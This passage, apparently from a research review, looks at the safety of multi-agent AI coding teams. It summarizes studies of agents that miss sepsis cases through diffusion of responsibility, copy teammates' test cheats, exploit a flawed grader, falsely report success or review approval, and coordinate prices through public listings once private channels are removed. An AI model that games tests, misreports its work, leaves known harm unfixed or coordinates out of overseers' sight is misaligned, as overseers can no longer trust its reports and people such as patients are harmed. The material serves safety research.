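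In Codex, a GPT-5.6 Sol lead with cheaper Luna workers passed 74.0% of the tests on the 30 ProgramBench tasks, compared with 76.2% for Sol alone, and cost slightly more. The lead could give Luna any kind of work, including writing code, so this doesn't contradict Cohere's result for Luna planners. But it suggests that a customer who uses cheap workers without restricting them to planning shouldn't expect Cohere's savings.

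Lyu and colleagues also tried a mixed Claude team, with an Opus 5.5 lead and Haiku 4.5 workers, on ten NL2Repo tasks. The team passed 88.0% of the tests, compared with 94.4% for Opus alone. Most of the difference came from one library. On the other nine, the team scored 93.4% and Opus alone scored 94.0%. NL2Repo's written specifications leave planners little to discover, so the benchmark is not a good test of the best use Cohere found for cheap workers.

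Current models still differ in how well they delegate. In one task from *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents improve the software that runs a language model on graphics processors (GPUs), and the score is the potential income per GPU-hour. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-6.1 Sol started any workers when the instructions allowed but did not require them. Requiring at least five delegated jobs raised Opus's result from $7.31 to $10.32 but cut GPT-6.1 Sol's from $9.70 to $2.09. Opus gave its workers substantial jobs and a GPU to run them on, while GPT-6.1 Sol kept the GPUs to itself and handed out small fixes. GPT-6.1 Sol also stopped rebuilding the central part of the software, although that rebuild had produced most of its income when it worked alone.

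## Safety questions the study did not test

Samway and colleagues measured teams' scores and costs, and they state that they did not evaluate safety. They name three risks for other researchers to study: agents that behave well individually may behave badly as a team, errors may spread when agents delegate work, and agents may communicate in ways that people find hard to audit.

All three risks have a counterpart in Cohere's harness. A worker sees only its subtask, so one told to "handle damaged rows" might skip them even though the customer insisted that the file converter never lose a record, and its part of the program would still appear to work.

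The agents share one sandbox, so another agent can build on a worker's mistake before the lead hears about it. Agents can also pass information through files in the sandbox, which a person who reads only their messages would miss. Under Cohere's guidance, the lead should treat workers' reports as evidence and not as authority, but leads did not check more as their teams of implementers grew.

### Teams that missed more sepsis cases

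*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good behavior carries over from a single agent to a team. It used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, and ran most setups about thirty times. Every agent in a team used the same model.

In the programming tasks, a project manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared their files and took instructions only from the manager, much like workers in Cohere's harness. The main difference is that this manager could not edit files, whereas Cohere's lead produces the final program.

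One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14. A program that stays within the budget therefore misses at least half the cases. The safety score is the share of cases caught, so it largely reflects whether the agents prioritized catching cases or staying within the budget.

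With Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was 59 points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In the other programming task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract many views while avoiding misinformation, but the most viewed articles were mostly misinformation. Here Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A customer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's general ability or from the team's behavior on a different task.

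Srinivasan and colleagues also had teams of eleven or twelve agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, such as one that wanted to get around sanctions. An AI judge rated the teams' proposals clearly less ethical than a single agent's for Opus 4.1 and somewhat less ethical for Opus 4.7. The gaps were smaller for the other models.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders, who are less likely to help when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real patient records. When they saw that it missed sepsis cases, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent.

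The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the logs of each run and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so the behaviors account for 84% of the original difference.

The 84% shows a strong association, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove cause, because they observed these behaviors and did not assign them. Sonnet also had each run's final result when it read the logs, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the recommender, the same behaviors accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

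### What restored the single agent's behavior

The researchers then tried to raise the teams' safety scores. In one version, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and every coder received it. The table shows how much each change raised the safety score of an ordinary team, with the single agent for comparison.

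| Setup | Sepsis: gain in points | Recommender: gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable remedy. It more than closed the gap on the sepsis task and closed about two thirds of it on the recommender. A safety lead alone was enough for the sepsis task but barely helped on the recommender. The specification did not make agents test more or notice more harm, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious about its own module.

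For the consulting proposals, the researchers appointed an ethics lead with authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, this raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a specification raised it further.

A group chat helped some models much more than others. On the sepsis task, it raised the Mythos Preview team's score by 54 points and lowered the Opus 4.6 team's by 3. Reviews by another coder, a dedicated agent or the manager did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either, nor did making coders report their concerns to the manager. The successful remedies seem to need one agent with both the job of checking the whole program and the power to change it.

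### Copying a teammate's cheat

Bad behavior can also start with one agent and spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were to treat test inputs like any others and to report any task the agent could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if its program passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

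Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, the model and setting Cohere used for its cheap workers. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

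Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record when the sentence was absent.

Catching cheats gave only partial protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When the warning was about a cheat with no label, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning was about an accepted cheat.

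The cheating habit could also carry over to a new problem with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Cohere's option to resume a worker with its old conversation might therefore carry a similar risk, but no one has tested it there.

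Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for Luna and from 17% to 58% for Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

These rates don't show how often ordinary teams cheat, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and code written without cheating could never pass every test. But agents can also start cheating without a planted example. Constantin (2026) describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Although the agents had been told not to cheat, 14% did, and a quarter reported the cheating.

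### Two hundred runs without a copy

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, looked for the same effect in a more ordinary setting, with one agent working on existing code. Claude Code, running on Haiku 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, worked on a program that added a 15% tax to a price. Two tests matched that rate, but a third expected 116 for a price of 100. Without changing the tests, the agent could pass all three only by writing a special case for that price.

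In some runs, the code already contained a special case for a different price, with a comment saying that someone had approved it. No agent added a new special case in any of the 200 runs. But in the 80 runs where the agent's own code contained the old one, no agent removed it.

This does not contradict Vaid's result, because the two setups differ in at least three ways:

- Vaid's agents saw a cheat that passed the very test they were stuck on. Mawer's agents saw a special case for another input and would have had to write their own.
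- Vaid's agents usually read an explicit statement that passing code is accepted. In Mawer's test, the sign of approval was a note left with old code.
- Vaid mostly used OpenAI's models, while Mawer used only Anthropic's.

The choice of model alone could explain the difference, since Opus 5.5 did not cheat in Vaid's experiments either. Running Luna on Mawer's program, or Haiku 5.5 in Vaid's teams, would help settle this.

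Claude models don't always resist copying cheats, though. Vaid, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that Opus 4.7 copied cheats from a teammate's code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts, and advises teams to fix their acceptance rules and delete old hacks. The untouched special cases suggest a less obvious problem when agents share files: a bad shortcut may survive even if no agent copies it.

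### False reports and hidden coordination

A lead also has to recognize when a worker's report is wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of them, including false claims that a review agent had approved the work. If each worker had an independent 2% chance of sending such a report, a lead with five workers would have about a 10% chance of receiving at least one, and a lead with sixteen would have about a 28% chance. A short assignment may well be safer than a full session, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows with team size.

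In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), an agent had to make decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could spot the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

This suggests a drawback of Cohere's larger planning teams. Their reports overlap less, which is efficient but leaves fewer contradictions to reveal a mistake. The lead can still run the original program to check a finding that looks wrong.

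Cohere's agents wrote to each other in ordinary language, mostly to the lead, so a person could read their messages. But reading messages may not be enough to detect coordination. Anthropic had agents compete as sellers in a simulated market. The agents agreed on minimum prices when they had a private channel, and when Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched each other's prices through the public listings. Cohere's agents could use their shared files to signal to each other in a similar way, although there is no evidence that they did.

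### Would a cheaper team be safer?

How much a team suffers from diffusion of responsibility probably depends on what the cheap workers do. When Luna workers only plan, the Sol lead writes and tests the whole program, so one agent has both the knowledge and the power to fix a problem. Such a team should suffer less than one that divides up the code, but no one has measured this.

Cheap implementers look riskier because they write most of the code in large teams, and Luna was quicker than Terra to cheat in Vaid's experiments. Hu and colleagues showed that code from small open models trained to cheat could cause leading closed models to cheat too. But no one has measured whether code from ordinary Luna workers would cause a Sol lead to cheat, and the sepsis experiment did not include mixed teams.

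Adding a safety lead would also use up part of the savings. Each worker in Cohere's all-Sol verification-only team cost roughly 17 cents, if the workers' share of the cost matched their share of the tokens. One more worker at that price would raise the 17-agent team's estimated cost of 77 cents by more than a fifth. Giving the job to the existing lead would cost almost nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues found that making their manager responsible for safety concerns did not reliably help, but that manager, unlike Cohere's lead, couldn't edit the code.

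ProgramBench is poorly suited to testing these questions because agents can't see its tests and have no conflicting goals. Commit0-Lite would be a better place to start, since agents can see its tests. Researchers could plant a faulty test in each library, forbid agents from writing special cases to pass it, and compare how often all-Sol and mixed teams cheat.
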